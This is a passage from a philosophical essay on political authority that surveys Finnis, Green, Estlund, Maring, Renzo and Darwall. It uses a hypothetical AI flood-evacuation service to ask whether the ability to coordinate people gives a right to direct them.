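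The other case is an occupying army that has unjustly invaded a country and driven out its government. The army ought to leave, but until it does, it must keep order, which means stopping looters and making sure that hospitals have supplies. It seems to have this duty because nobody else can do the job. The duty cannot come from the justice of the invasion or the consent of the inhabitants, because the invasion was unjust and the inhabitants did not consent.

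Another possible explanation is that the army owes the inhabitants a replacement for the police it drove away. Someone who breaks a farmer's fence has to keep the cattle off the road for a similar reason. To separate the two explanations, suppose that the government had already collapsed when the army arrived. The army would still seem to have some duty to stop the looting if it easily could, so ability probably matters. But the duty would be less demanding than if the army had caused the disorder.

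The inhabitants' duties to the army are less clear. They should not loot, but they had that duty before the army gave any orders. They may have reason to observe a curfew that keeps people safe, but it does not follow that they must pay taxes to the occupier or hand over members of the resistance. The Hague Regulations of 1907, part of the law of war, make a similar distinction. An occupier must restore public order as far as it can and respect the country's existing laws unless absolutely prevented, but it may not make the inhabitants swear allegiance to it. So an army can have a duty to govern but only a narrow claim to the inhabitants' cooperation.

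Finnis sometimes seems willing to infer more than this. In a footnote, he finds sound philosophy in the formula the British Crown used to claim jurisdiction over its protectorates. The formula listed "usage" and "sufferance" alongside treaties and grants as lawful means of acquiring power. Sufferance means that people put up with something. The inhabitants of an occupied city put up with the occupation, but most of them would not think that doing so helped to make it lawful.

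### Ability, rivals and tasks

Green also raised three difficulties for task-efficacy. One is that a candidate may be able to prove its capacity to rule only by trying. Suppose each resident of the flooded town will follow a new AI service only if she expects at least 60 per cent of the others to follow it. Everyone follows if they all expect 80 per cent to follow, but nobody does if they all expect 40 per cent. The service and its message are the same in both cases, so whether it can coordinate the town depends on what residents believe about each other, and its first message may change those beliefs.

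This makes it hard to say who has a duty to govern before anyone has tried, and it may encourage people to try. A colonel whose coup fails is a criminal, but one whose coup succeeds can claim that his success proves he had the ability, and therefore the duty, to govern. Finnis could reply that he asks only whether people will probably comply, which can often be estimated in advance. That reply works well for a government with a long record but less well for a newcomer, whose chances of success depend on whether people think it can succeed.

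Several candidates may also be able to coordinate people. Suppose a radio station and a fire brigade with loudspeakers could each have reached the whole town, as the service could. Any of the three could get everyone onto one road if the other two kept quiet, so ability cannot explain why one rather than another should direct the evacuation. Finnis avoids giving all three authority by requiring that people follow one source to the exclusion of its rivals. But then nobody has authority until one of them has prevailed, perhaps by speaking first or drowning out the others.

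That may be good enough in an emergency. If ten swimmers could each save a drowning child, the others should make way for whoever dives in first. But it is a much worse way to choose a government that will last for decades. Finnis could agree, since his principle is meant for cases where people have no authoritative way to settle who should rule.

Green's remaining difficulty is that calling an activity a "task" may already assume that it is necessary, since a task is something that somebody has to do. A defender of task-efficacy has to show that the community needs some outcome, that people must coordinate to get it, and that they can coordinate only if someone directs them. Often only some of these claims are true. A town needs bread, for example, and its farmers, millers and bakers have to fit their plans together to supply it. They usually do this through prices and habit, without anyone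 having a right to tell them what to do.

Finnis's broad definition of a coordination problem makes this difficulty worse. In his notes, he says that such problems range from cases where people's interests coincide to almost pure conflict. He adds that a legislator should not treat even a pure conflict as such, because each party might have been in the other's position. A landlord and a tenant may want opposite things today, but people in general have an interest in a rule about evictions that both landlords and tenants can live with. This is a sensible way to think about legislation, but it also means that a ruler could describe almost any dispute as a coordination problem, and so as part of its task.

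### The coordinator that keeps finding new tasks

Green considered a "supremely salient coordinator", a ruler so conspicuous that people follow whatever it announces. Such a ruler might keep discovering necessary tasks that only it can perform. If being the only one able to perform such a task gives it a right to direct people, each discovery would extend its authority.

The flood service could follow this path even if its owners had no bad intentions. After the flood, the residents remember that the service worked. The following winter it staggers their journeys to work, because everyone loses time when they all leave at eight. People then find it convenient for the service to set school hours to match, and shop hours to match the schools. At each stage, having a shared timetable is better than having none, and only the service can get people to accept one. By now few residents listen to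 the town hall's announcements, so the town hall has become less able to settle even the problems it used to handle.

The emphasis on duty makes this worse. Someone who has only a right to take on a task can decline it, but if ability brings a duty to govern, a coordinator that finds something else useful to coordinate would fail in that duty by holding back.

Green answered that a ruler who claims unnecessary tasks is making a mistake, and that one who does so often will lose its authority. This is a fair reply to the case of a ruler who invents problems. If the service told everyone to eat dinner at seven, claiming that people must settle on a time, it would be wrong, because people can eat whenever they like. A government that did this every week would lose any claim to be acting for the common good.

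The answer works less well against a ruler whose claims have become true. Once people have stopped listening to the town hall, the service is correct when it says that nobody else can set the timetable. It may have been correct at every earlier stage too, since each extension did save people time. The problem is that the town has lost its other ways of organising itself, and counting the service's errors would not reveal this.

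The service's errors may go undetected. Suppose the two roads are not equally good after all. The town empties in 40 minutes if everyone drives south and in an hour if everyone drives north. Anyone who goes against the crowd gets stuck and takes two hours. The service tells everyone to go north. A resident is right to obey, because she gets out in an hour instead of two. But each resident takes 20 minutes longer than if the service had sent everyone south, and nobody notices because nobody saw how long that would have taken.

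Raz's normal justification thesis does not reveal the mistake either, at least when applied to each resident separately, because each resident still does better by following the service than by acting on her own judgment. She could not by herself have brought about the plan that would have been best for her.

Suppose an engineer works out that the South road would have been faster. She cannot use this knowledge by driving south alone next time, because only the service can get the whole town to change roads together. People can therefore know that a coordinator is making mistakes and still have reason to follow it. It may have lost its legitimate authority by then, but it would keep its de facto authority until they found another way to coordinate.

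Green's answer works in practice only if someone other than the coordinator examines the plans it rejected, publishes the results and can move people to a different source of instructions. Auditors, courts, newspapers and opposition parties do some of this for governments. But an agent can settle coordination problems even where no such institutions exist, and a very successful coordinator may find them a nuisance. Green's answer also leaves open what rate of bad decisions is too high. A ruler that makes ten bad decisions in a thousand may be better than any alternative, but those ten may also be the decisions that mattered most.

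Finnis accepts Aquinas's idea that the common good is served when particular people look after particular goods. Parents look after their own children, and it would be bad for everyone if a ruler took over, however well it did the job. On this view, a coordinator that takes over everything damages the good it is supposed to serve. Finnis also argues that even a ruler who governs alone is bound by its own rules until it changes them. The service would then have to obey a published limit on its powers, but it could still amend the limit.

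### Parliament and the Disney Corporation

Green's delegation argument applies even to a coordinator that makes no mistakes. If effectiveness were all that justified a government, he argued, Parliament could hand its powers to the Disney Corporation, provided that Disney could settle the country's coordination problems at least as well and people would comply. On this pure task-efficacy view, Parliament would have no claim to rule that Disney lacked, so the transfer would not be wrong. If Disney would do the job better, Parliament might even have a duty to step aside.

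Most people would think that Parliament had no business doing this, even if Disney would govern well, as the example supposes. They could still accept Parliament paying a company to print passports or run a ferry, because Parliament would keep the power to change the terms and end the contract. In Green's example, Parliament gives away the power to decide. John Locke made a similar point in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), arguing that the people give a legislature the power to make laws but not the power to make other legislators.

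Green suggested that rulers hold their office through a relation of trust or consent, which effectiveness cannot explain. In the law of trusts, for comparison, a trustee who manages money for an orphan has to be competent, but competence did not make her the trustee. A more skilful investor cannot take over the fund by pointing to his results, and the trustee cannot simply give it to him, because she holds it for someone else and on terms she did not set. If members of Parliament hold power in a similar way, that would explain why they may use it but not give it away.

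Consent is also more plausible here than as a source of the duty to obey. Few citizens have agreed to obey the law, but officials usually have agreed to govern. They stand for election or apply for a post, and many take an oath. If a prime minister complains about the burdens of office, we can reasonably reply that she sought the job. The driver at the crash did not seek her role, which is one reason her responsibilities are much smaller.

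Effectiveness still matters. In *The Germ of Justice* (2023), a collection that includes a version of the 2007 article, Green writes that a legal system exists only if it is generally effective. But he also holds that nothing is law merely because it would be reasonable or efficient for it to be law. People must have made it in a way that they recognise as making law. Public office may be similar, in that a person does not become mayor merely because it would be efficient for her to be mayor.

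The delegation argument supports the claim that effectiveness is not enough more strongly than the claim that consent is what is missing. A hereditary king could not normally sell his crown to a more capable neighbour either, although his subjects had never consented to his rule. People might have explained this by custom or by the will of God. Rulers' inability to give their powers away shows that they hold them on some terms, but it does not by itself show that those terms depend on trust or consent. Green's two favourable cases also need explaining, since nobody had entrusted the driver or the army with anything. The simplest explanation is that an emergency can give someone a temporary duty to act and a narrow claim to cooperation, while holding an office requires a relation of the kind Green describes.

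### What a defender of Finnis could say

Finnis had already written that, where there is a constitution, people should normally follow the ruler it designates. A defender of Finnis could therefore say that Parliament may not transfer its powers to Disney because the constitution gives them to Parliament. That answer is enough if the constitution forbids the transfer, but a constitution might permit it, and a legislature with unlimited power to change the law could perhaps authorise it. The transfer would still seem wrong, so the objection to it cannot rest entirely on the constitution.

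A better reply is that Finnis meant effectiveness in serving the common good. In *Grounds of Law and Legal Theory* (2007), his response to the papers on his work in the same volume, Finnis argues that the common good gives people reason to exercise authority and to accept it, even when order has broken down. He includes respect for human rights and the rule of law in the common good. A company that has to serve its shareholders might coordinate people very efficiently and still fail by this standard. Green could change the example so that Disney has a new charter, adopts a bill of rights and serves only the public. Many people would still object, but probably less, which suggests that part of the original reaction was suspicion of Disney's motives.

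The defender could also say that taking part in government is itself a good. Finnis follows Aristotle in describing a citizen as someone who shares in ruling as well as being ruled. He borrows an example from the philosopher Yves Simon, in which a few hundred farmers meet as rulers to decide their community's affairs, then return to their fields as subjects bound by what they decided. If they handed everything over to Disney, they would be only subjects, however well Disney governed. This would explain what is wrong with the transfer without relying on consent.

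This is probably the defender's best answer, but it makes a large concession. If it matters who governs and whether the governed take part, then finding out who can get people to act together is not enough to tell who has authority. Finnis may accept that, given how much he includes in the common good. But in 1980 he held that the best form of government varies with circumstances, and that in some circumstances the rule of one person is best. So he could not say that the loss of participation always defeats a ruler's claim to authority.

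A defender could ask Green where the trust he proposes came from. Finnis thought that lawyers had misled philosophers on this point. When someone claims a power, a lawyer asks what transaction created it, then who authorised that transaction, and so on. Finnis thought this habit was reasonable within a legal system but could not explain how the first authority arose. If a majority votes to entrust power to an assembly, the minority is bound only if something already makes the vote binding on them. Green can accept this and still be right about Parliament, because those who hold a power now may hold it for others even if its origin is unclear.

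### Handing over the evacuation

Suppose that the town hall, unlike in the original example, can still make a decision and wants the AI service to run the evacuation. The delegation argument gives different results depending on what the town hall delegates. If the mayor chooses the North road and the service only passes on that choice, any duty residents have to go north comes from the mayor's decision.

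The mayor might instead let the service choose the road, for this flood only, and keep the power to overrule it. This is like sending a traffic officer to a junction and letting him decide which cars go first. The service's ability to reach everyone is a good reason to pick it for the job, but its instructions bind residents because the mayor told them to follow it, and the mayor remains responsible for the result. Nothing in Green's argument counts against this kind of delegation, and town halls could not function without it.

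The case would resemble Disney if the council permanently gave the service all its emergency powers, including the power to decide what counts as an emergency. On a pure task-efficacy view, this would be acceptable if the service did the job at least as well as the council. On Green's view, the council would be giving away something it held for the residents, and even a perfect record of evacuations would not make that permissible. A defender of Finnis could agree, since the residents would have lost their share in governing, but would have to weigh this loss against the lives the service might save.

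Arguments that base the right to rule on a duty to govern face a further problem, because they apply only to something that can have duties. If the service cannot have duties, its ability to coordinate people cannot give it a right to rule in this way. The duty might fall on the company that operates the service. The argument would then give authority to the company, and the council would have handed its powers to a corporation after all.

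A transfer can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the council keeps the legal power to overrule the service but, after several successful years, sells its sirens and lets its emergency planners go. When the next flood comes, the mayor can still revoke the service's powers, but she can no longer reach the residents, so only the service can direct the evacuation. Someone who thinks effectiveness is enough for authority would have to say that the service has thereby acquired its own claim to direct it. On the trust view, the service still has only the powers the council lent it, and the council has failed the residents by making itself unable in practice to take them back.

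## 2008 to 2020: Consent, and whether the loudest voice has authority

Many people would say that the flood service has no authority because the residents never agreed to give it any. The general view behind this reply is consent theory, which holds that no adult is under another's authority without having agreed to be. Green had used consent to explain why officials have a duty to govern, but consent theorists use it to explain why anyone has a duty to obey.

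The political philosopher David Estlund points out in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) that hardly anyone disputes that agreeing to obey someone, without threats or fraud, can give that person authority. The disputed claim is that only consent can do this. Consent theorists often defend that claim by saying that people are naturally free, but Estlund thinks this does not support it. If natural freedom means that people are under no authority until they consent, it only repeats the claim. If it means that authority always needs some moral justification, it leaves open whether consent is the only one. David Hume argued instead from the fact that people are nearly equal in strength and intelligence. At most, this shows that nobody has authority by being naturally superior. It would also be an odd argument to use against an AI system, which might not be nearly equal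 to people in these respects.

Under consent theory, the flood service has no authority over residents merely because they all chose to install it. Estlund assumes that a passenger does not accept a flight attendant's authority merely by boarding a plane, because nobody can consent without realising it. Likewise, people who installed an app to check the weather did not knowingly agree to obey it. Even explicit consent might be doubtful if an AI could influence what people agreed to.

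But few of the residents ever agreed to obey the town hall either. In a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund credits John Simmons with the influential argument that if consent theory is correct, hardly anyone is under political authority. In *Consent & Its Cousins*, Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent". Philosophers have tried to solve it by counting more things as consent, such as tacit agreement or what people would have agreed to if asked. Edmundson notes that these have seemed untrue to the core idea of willing consent.

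A consent theorist could accept that most governments lack authority. Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism*, came close to this. He thought that people have a duty to decide for themselves what they ought to do, and that they fail in that duty when they treat someone else's command as final. The only solution he found was for every member of a community to vote on every law, with one vote against enough to defeat it. The members could also agree unanimously on principles for settling disputes. A board that applied those principles would have authority even over a member who lost his case, because he had voted for them. Wolff conceded that his conditions were "impossibly restrictive". Under them, a town could give an AI service authority over its evacuations, but a single resident could prevent it.

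### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund wanted to keep some role for consent while making authority harder to escape. He noticed that in consent theory, agreement creates authority only if it meets certain standards, but refusal blocks authority even when the person has no decent reason to refuse.

In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe would be wrong to refuse. According to consent theory, if he refused, she would have no authority over him, though he might still have a duty to help the injured. Estlund finds it implausible that Joe could escape her authority by being despicable. He concludes that the refusal is void and that she has the same authority over Joe as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he used it to argue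 that a democracy that is good enough at making decisions has authority over citizens who never consented to it.

Estlund thinks the attendant can have authority without asking for consent. Suppose Jodi is in Joe's position, except that nobody asks her to agree to obey. Her answer would have made no difference, since a refusal would have been void, so Estlund sees no reason why she should escape the attendant's authority just because she wasn't asked.

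Some wrongful refusals still count, however. If you have lent me your car several times and I meanly refuse to lend you mine, you still may not take it. Edmundson gave the example of a rich man who very wrongly refuses $5 to a poor man who needs it for food. It would be strange to treat the money as if it had already changed hands. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, answered that a transfer would permit the poor man to do things, such as guard the money when the rich man tried to take it back. Normative consent only gives Joe a duty and does not permit anyone to do anything to him.

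This difference is real but may not be enough. Estlund wants a person's wrongful refusal to be void when a government demands a large part of her income in tax, but effective when someone wants to touch her, however gently. He therefore has to explain why people have a weightier interest in avoiding the touch than in avoiding the duty to pay. In the later chapter he admits that he has not explained this, and that the theory needs more work before anyone should accept it.

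Many readers have also wondered why the imaginary agreement matters. If the needs of the injured make it wrong for Joe to refuse, perhaps those needs explain his duty to obey without any mention of consent. Estlund replies that whether a person ought to accept a new authority is a different question from whether he is already under one. Suppose a driver asks her passenger to follow her reasonable instructions about looking after the car. Even someone who thinks she has no authority yet can see that refusing would be rude, perhaps rude enough to be wrong. On Estlund's view, the facts of the case explain why the passenger must agree, and his duty to agree explains the driver's authority. This shows that the theory is not circular, but it doesn't show that the duty to agree is needed to explain the authority.

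*Against Normative Consent* (2016) attributes the idea's appeal to its combination of consent's straightforward moral force with the wide reach of natural duties, which people have whether or not they accept them. Because of that reach, the idea is a poor defence against a coordinator that nobody appointed. Suppose the flood service had asked each resident to agree to follow its instructions until the town was empty. A resident who refused out of spite would probably have acted wrongly. If so, normative consent implies that her refusal was void and the service had authority over her.

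But she could have given a better answer, that she would take whichever road the service announced to everyone but would promise nothing more. This would deny the service authority, and it seems hard to fault, since one announcement is all the town needs. Joe can't answer the attendant this way. The attendant needs him to do a series of things that neither of them can foresee, and she has no time to persuade him of each one. Estlund also says that her authority has something to do with her training and position, which give her some tendency to lead well. Normative consent therefore gives more authority to a competent coordinator that has to keep directing people through a changing emergency than to one that only has to name a road. If the bridges were failing one after another and the service was good at finding new routes, it would look much more like the attendant.

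A long-running service's claim to authority might also rest on the harm that people do by not complying. Henry Richardson had asked why citizens of a working democracy would have any duty to promise obedience, when most of them obey anyway. Estlund answered that many more might obey if they thought they were bound to. He cited an official estimate that the United States had lost $353 billion to tax evasion in 2001, and conjectured that the harm from all non-compliance of this kind was serious enough to create a duty to promise obedience. But he warned against relying on compliance that rests only on people's belief that the regime has authority. If everyone follows the flood service because they think it has a right to direct them, their belief may keep traffic moving, but it is not evidence that the service has that right.

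### Foghorn Wilson

Edmundson's best-known challenge to Estlund also takes place after a plane crash. George "Foghorn" Wilson, one of the survivors, starts ordering people around in a booming voice. In a later version, the crowd has to act together to survive, and several plans would work. You shout one plan but nobody can hear you over the panic, and then everybody hears Foghorn shout a different one. Everyone now ought to follow his plan, although yours was just as good. Edmundson thought this duty did not come from any authority Foghorn had.

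Foghorn has much less to recommend him than the flight attendant, since he has no training, no position and no knowledge that the others lack. The flood service, as first described, is in the same situation, because it reaches everyone but has no special information about the roads. If loudness gives Foghorn no authority, it is hard to see why reach would give the service any.

Estlund agreed that Foghorn lacks authority, but denied that this was a problem for normative consent. He meant his theory to explain where authority comes from in clear cases, and did not claim that it could identify authority in unclear ones. He could still classify some of the unclear cases. When a drowning man shouts "Get in and help me!", people should help him, but they would have the same duty if he had only shouted that he was drowning. His command matters only because people learn from it that he needs help.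 The petulant child of a tyrant is harder to classify. People must do what the child says, but only because his father will unleash havoc if they don't.

Foghorn's command matters more than the drowning man's. The passengers would have no duty to follow Foghorn if he had simply started singing, so his voice alone is not enough to create that duty. On Estlund's account, he still lacks authority because his leadership ends as soon as he points people in the wrong direction. Authority survives errors that are not too great. Suppose the flight attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages, and Joe correctly believes it would be wiser to find fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should fetch the bandages unless the stakes were especially high, because the flight attendant is in charge.

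However, people must sometimes follow a mistaken instruction for the sake of coordination alone. When the flood service mistakenly sent the whole town along the slower of two roads, each resident still had good reason to take it, because going against the crowd would have been even slower. The example counts against Estlund's claim that if people must obey Foghorn even when he is wrong, more than coordination is involved.

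The better cases for Estlund are errors that one person can correct without disturbing anyone else. If Joe can fetch the water first without confusing or delaying anyone, coordination gives him no reason to fetch the bandages. Some people will still think he should do as the attendant says, but fewer will think so if the order came from Foghorn. This suggests that Estlund's distinction has some merit, but also that the difference comes from the attendant's training and job. Foghorn can coordinate the passengers just as well, so the ability to coordinate them is not what gives her instructions extra weight.

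### The captain and the passenger

Wolff had described a similar case four decades earlier, in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), the first chapter of his book. He imagines being on a sinking ship where the captain is giving orders for manning the lifeboats and everyone else is obeying because he is the captain. Wolff decides to do as the captain says, since disobedience would cause harmful confusion. He allows that the captain's order may be what makes the action desirable. But he denies that he is obeying the captain in the strict sense, because he would have done the same thing, for the same reasons, if a passenger had started giving orders and the others had followed them.

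This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat appointed and unappointed coordinators differently. If the only reason to follow the captain is that other people are following him, the passenger has as good a claim to authority as he does. Wolff concluded that neither has authority, but someone who accepts Finnis's principle could conclude from the same comparison that both do. The case shows that the two are alike as coordinators, but not which conclusion is right.

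Wolff also leaves out some differences between them. The captain's employers chose him for the job, and he probably knows how to lower the boats. If he orders people into the wrong boat, an inquiry can later ask him why. These differences need not change what Wolff should do in the next five minutes, which was his point, but they may affect whether the captain had a right to give the order.

### Maring's test

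Luke Maring turned the thought behind these cases into a general test in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (2017). Maring argues that, because authority is a special and controversial status, we should attribute it only if we find a duty or permission that authority would plausibly explain and that we cannot explain equally well without it. The test applies Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should include no unnecessary assumptions.

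The crowd should follow Foghorn's plan and not yours, but this is no reason to suppose that he has authority. People need a shared plan, his plan will work, and they can hear him but can't hear you. These facts explain why the crowd should follow his plan just as well as the claim that he has some authority you lack, and they assume less.

Maring contrasts Foghorn with the government of Consentia, an imaginary country borrowed from Himma. Every citizen of Consentia has expressly consented to obey the government's laws, one of which forbids reckless driving. Reckless driving would be wrong even without the law, because it endangers people. But a Consentian who drives recklessly also does wrong by ignoring a law he helped to make authoritative. An explanation based only on the danger would leave out this second wrong, so the government passes the test.

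A sceptic could say that the reckless Consentian has broken his word as well as endangered people. The duty to keep one's word is as familiar as the duty not to endanger people, and it seems to explain the additional wrong without giving the government any special status. Maring could reply that the citizens' word gave the government its authority, so it is part of the explanation that appeals to authority and not an alternative to it. But Estlund could say the same about the needs of the injured passengers, which on his view help to give the attendant her authority. Maring can't treat the source of a supposed authority as a rival explanation in one case and not in the other without further argument.

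He can still distinguish the cases by asking which instructions people have to follow. The Consentians agreed to obey the laws in general, so they have some duty to obey even a harmless but pointless law. The crowd has to follow Foghorn only because of what his plan will achieve, so if he orders everyone to hum on the way to the exit, they have no duty to do it.

Maring thinks that many defences of the state fail in the way Foghorn does. They argue that the state is the best or only body able to do something important, then add a principle that this ability gives the state authority. He lists Finnis among those who argue this way. He includes Raz only if Raz meant the normal justification thesis to be sufficient for authority, which Raz seems in places to deny. Governments solve coordination problems on a vast scale, but Maring thinks this makes them like Foghorn, because they can "speak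 loudly".

Maring poses a dilemma for these theories. Sometimes following an instruction does some good apart from any authority behind it, and that good explains the duty to follow it. When following it does no good, it is at least as plausible that people have no duty to do so. If panicking passengers are watching Joe and would strike out on their own if he disobeyed, he should fetch the bandages to avoid chaos. If nobody would be affected by his disobedience, he should get the water, because that would help the injured more. Maring compares getting the water to driving slightly above the speed limit when traffic conditions make it a little safer for everyone.

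The philosopher Christopher Wellman had tried to justify a duty to obey the law without relying on the good that each act of obedience does. He argued that states rescue people from the dangers of life without government, that everyone must do a fair share of the rescuing, and that a citizen's share is to obey the law. On his view, someone who disobeys to do good in his own way, such as by giving to charity, takes more freedom of choice than his fellow citizens have. Maring replies that this can't explain a duty to obey a law that does no good. Everyone could disobey such a law without causing harm, so a person who disobeys it takes only a freedom that everyone else could have too. The same reply works against part of Finnis's argument about the farmer on the riverbank. Fairness may require the farmer to accept a burdensome rule if other people's benefits depend on it, but it is less clear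 that fairness requires this when nothing depends on the rule.

Joe may be wrong to think that his obedience does no good. Maring accepts that this could be a reason to obey as a rule of thumb, but he denies that it creates a duty when the rule gives the wrong answer. He borrows an example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in which a nautical almanac is right ninety-nine times in a hundred but gives a sailor no reason to follow it the other time. This seems right about what the sailor ought to do given all the facts. But a sailor who can't tell which entry is mistaken has to follow the almanac every time. Residents fleeing a flood are in much the same position, because they usually can't tell which of the service's instructions are keeping the roads clear. Someone who agrees with Maring would still advise the residents to follow nearly all the instructions.

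### What the right would add

On Maring's deflationary view, people have a duty to follow the coordinator, but the coordinator has no right to direct them. This may not reassure someone who worries about the power of an AI system, because the flood service can change what thousands of people ought to do by choosing one word instead of another, whether or not it has any right to choose. This raises the question of what the right would add.

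Authority might add a duty to follow instructions that serve no purpose. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who thinks no government has authority, imagines a lifeboat that is taking on water. Some of the passengers have put a man called Bob in charge, and he starts issuing orders. Huemer thinks the passengers have to help bail, but they don't have to obey Bob. It would be absurd to think Bob could require them to whip themselves, or to pay Sally $50 because she helped him get elected.

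In *Natural Duties and Political Authority* (2013), part of a symposium on Huemer's book, Renzo objected that bailing is a misleading example because each passenger can do it without the others. He changed the case so that the boat is sound but has to reach land, and none of the passengers can swim. They won't get there just by rowing as hard as they can. They also have to settle on a technique, a direction and whose turn it is to rest. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and even well-meaning passengers may disagree about which to use, so someone has to decide. Renzo thinks much of justice is similar. People may have a natural right to own property, but this doesn't determine what the rules about taxation or inheritance should be.

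Renzo argues that Bob's authority covers only the task of getting the boat to shore. Bob can't order people to dance for him, just as a boss can't decide whom an employee dates, even if the employee would be happier with the boss's choice. Bob also has no authority to order anything seriously unjust, such as beating up the children on board. But Renzo thinks Bob keeps his authority when he makes ordinary mistakes about rowing, such as choosing a needlessly long route or telling people to sit in a particular way because he wrongly thinks it will make the boat go faster.

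A deflationary view can explain the duty to row along the longer route, because everyone else is rowing that way and a passenger who pulls in a different direction will only slow them down. The view can't explain a duty to sit as Bob says if sitting differently would affect nobody. Renzo and Maring therefore disagree about where people have to sit, but hardly at all about what they have to do to reach the shore.

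This disagreement would be trivial if Bob gave only one order, but it matters more when a coordinator gives instructions all day. After the evacuation, the flood service might tell residents to keep location sharing on for a month and report each morning where they slept. On Maring's view, residents could ignore these instructions if they did nobody any good. If the service had authority over the evacuation and its aftermath, it would not have to justify each instruction separately. Residents would have some duty to comply even with useless ones, though other considerations might outweigh that duty.

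Huemer and Renzo disagree less than one might expect about resistance to serious wrongs. Huemer points out that we expect companies to do wrong sometimes, but do not conclude that they are entitled to do it. We condemn them and demand amends, and he thinks we should treat states the same way. Renzo agrees that people may condemn a government, demand amends and replace it. He thinks this is compatible with the state's authority, because stronger duties can override the duty to obey. But he accepts that people will rarely be able to exercise these rights. That would be a serious problem if people could organise resistance to a service only through the service itself.

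A right might also protect a coordinator from being replaced. In a 2020 blog post, the philosopher Jason Brennan argued that when it matters that people coordinate but not how, they should follow whatever pattern actually emerges. If the law says to drive on the left but everyone drives on the right, a driver should keep to the right. *The Indispensability of Unilateral Coercion* (2020), posted on the same blog the next day, applies this idea to an island that has no government. A man calling himself King William lands there, and his soldiers enforce a code of private law so successfully that the islanders come to trust one another to follow it. Meanwhile, a democratic alliance invites everyone to meetings to draw up a different code. An islander who followed the alliance's code would be acting on rules that nobody else expected, so it seems that he should follow the king's. The post concludes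 that even warlords sometimes have genuine political authority, when their use of force is the best available way to get people to coordinate.

This does not follow from Brennan's example. The government's rule in that example had no force because nobody followed it. William's code has force because the islanders rely on it, and it would lose that force if they all began to rely on the alliance's code instead. William has authority only if the islanders must obey his next law even before they have reason to expect one another to follow it. The post also allows that a shared order can have authority without a ruler, which suggests that the islanders' duty never depended on William's having a right to rule.

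The paper's advice to the islanders is more persuasive. Once people have reliable basic legal protections, they should reform the system from within so that everyone has a share in it. For the flooded town, this would mean following the service tonight and setting up something better before next spring. The deflationary view makes such a change easier to justify. Suppose the mayor gets the sirens working halfway through the evacuation. She may need a right to overrule the service if it has authority, but if it has none, she can take over without wronging it. She still should not send people south while half the town is on the North road.

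The service also does not need authority to use force. Wellman argued that anyone may coerce a person when it is the only way to secure something very important for others and does not burden that person too much. In his example, Beth may take Cathy's car without asking if that is the only way to save Amy's life. Maring accepts this for the sake of argument and observes that Beth needs no special status to take the car. If closing the South road were the only way to prevent a deadly jam, the service would be permitted to close it, and so would a farmer with a tractor.

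The biggest change is in whom people answer to when they disobey. Wolff held that a duty to obey an authority is owed to the person who has the authority, not to the people the command benefits. Suppose Sam ignores the flood service's message and drives south. If the service has authority, he wrongs it, or whoever stands behind it; otherwise he wrongs Nora and the other drivers he puts at risk. If he had left so early that he was miles away before anyone else reached the junction, Nora would have no complaint, and on the deflationary view neither would the service.

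## 2009 to 2025: Whether authority needs standing as well as results

Whether Sam wrongs the flood service as well as Nora when he ignores its message depends on what authority involves. The American moral philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks an agent has authority over people only if they have to answer to it for disobeying. In a series of papers that began in 2009, he used this idea against Raz's normal justification thesis, the view that people who do better by following someone's directives are normally under her authority. Darwall argued that someone is not entitled to direct people just because her directives benefit them. She also needs standing, a relation to them that entitles her to tell them what to do and hold them to it.

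The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with Darwall's example of a financial adviser. Her client would do better by following her instructions than by choosing investments himself, so she seems to pass Raz's test. But if he ignores her and loses his savings, he has been foolish without wronging her, and she has no right to demand that he account for himself.

### Advisers and alarm clocks

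*Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas 2011) sets out Darwall's own account in detail. The account ties together four ideas: the authority to make a demand, a valid demand, responsibility to whoever makes it, and a reason to comply that comes from the demand itself. Each implies the others, and none follows from anything else, such as how much good compliance would do. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and he has to answer to you if he doesn't. A bystander can object too, as a member of the moral community. Neither of you needs to be wiser than he is, and your demand is valid even if he ignores it. Darwall therefore thinks that the power to get people to obey, which Finnis treated as nearly decisive, is irrelevant to whether someone has authority.

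He also accuses Raz of offering the wrong kind of reason. He takes the point from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that the usefulness of blaming people does not show that they deserve blame. Similarly, the town might benefit from treating the flood service as if it were in charge, but that benefit would not put it in charge.

Another of Darwall's examples is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do better by treating the recording as a binding order, but it would be odd to say that he owes the clock an explanation if he goes back to sleep. Darwall thinks the same would be true if the owner hired a person to stand by the bed and give the order, so his objection doesn't depend on the clock being a machine.

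Raz replied that Darwall had confused the power to impose duties, which Raz's thesis was meant to explain, with a right to rule, which subjects would violate by disobeying. For Raz, a duty is a reason that applies to people whatever they want, and the duties that authorities impose also exclude some competing reasons. People can have such a duty without owing it to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees with Raz on the charge about the wrong kind of reason. If his account of duty is right, people who meet his conditions have a duty, not just a reason to act as if they had one.

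This reply would let the flood service bind Sam without giving it any complaint against him. But it does not fully deal with the example of the financial adviser, because her client does not seem to have a duty to buy the shares she recommends, even one owed to nobody. Raz could say that her instructions are conditional advice, since people need not try to make as much money as possible. That answer would not help Sam, who cannot simply decide that he doesn't care about blocking the junction.

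Star and Delmas defend Raz by accepting what Darwall finds absurd. They suggest that a life coach who reliably knows what is good for a client could have practical authority over him, and that perhaps an alarm clock could too. They also think that a stranger's shout that the ice is giving way under your feet is authoritative because you ought to listen, even if you owe the stranger nothing. On this view, a machine can have authority simply by reliably issuing directives that help people act on their reasons.

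The flood service would easily qualify, but only for something much weaker than the authority a government claims. A government claims that people must follow some of its instructions even when they cannot see the sense in them, and that it may hold them responsible if they don't. The stranger on the riverbank only hopes that people will see the sense in the instructions. If "authority" covers everything that people would be wise to heed, then a good map has authority too, which can be explained without a theory of government.

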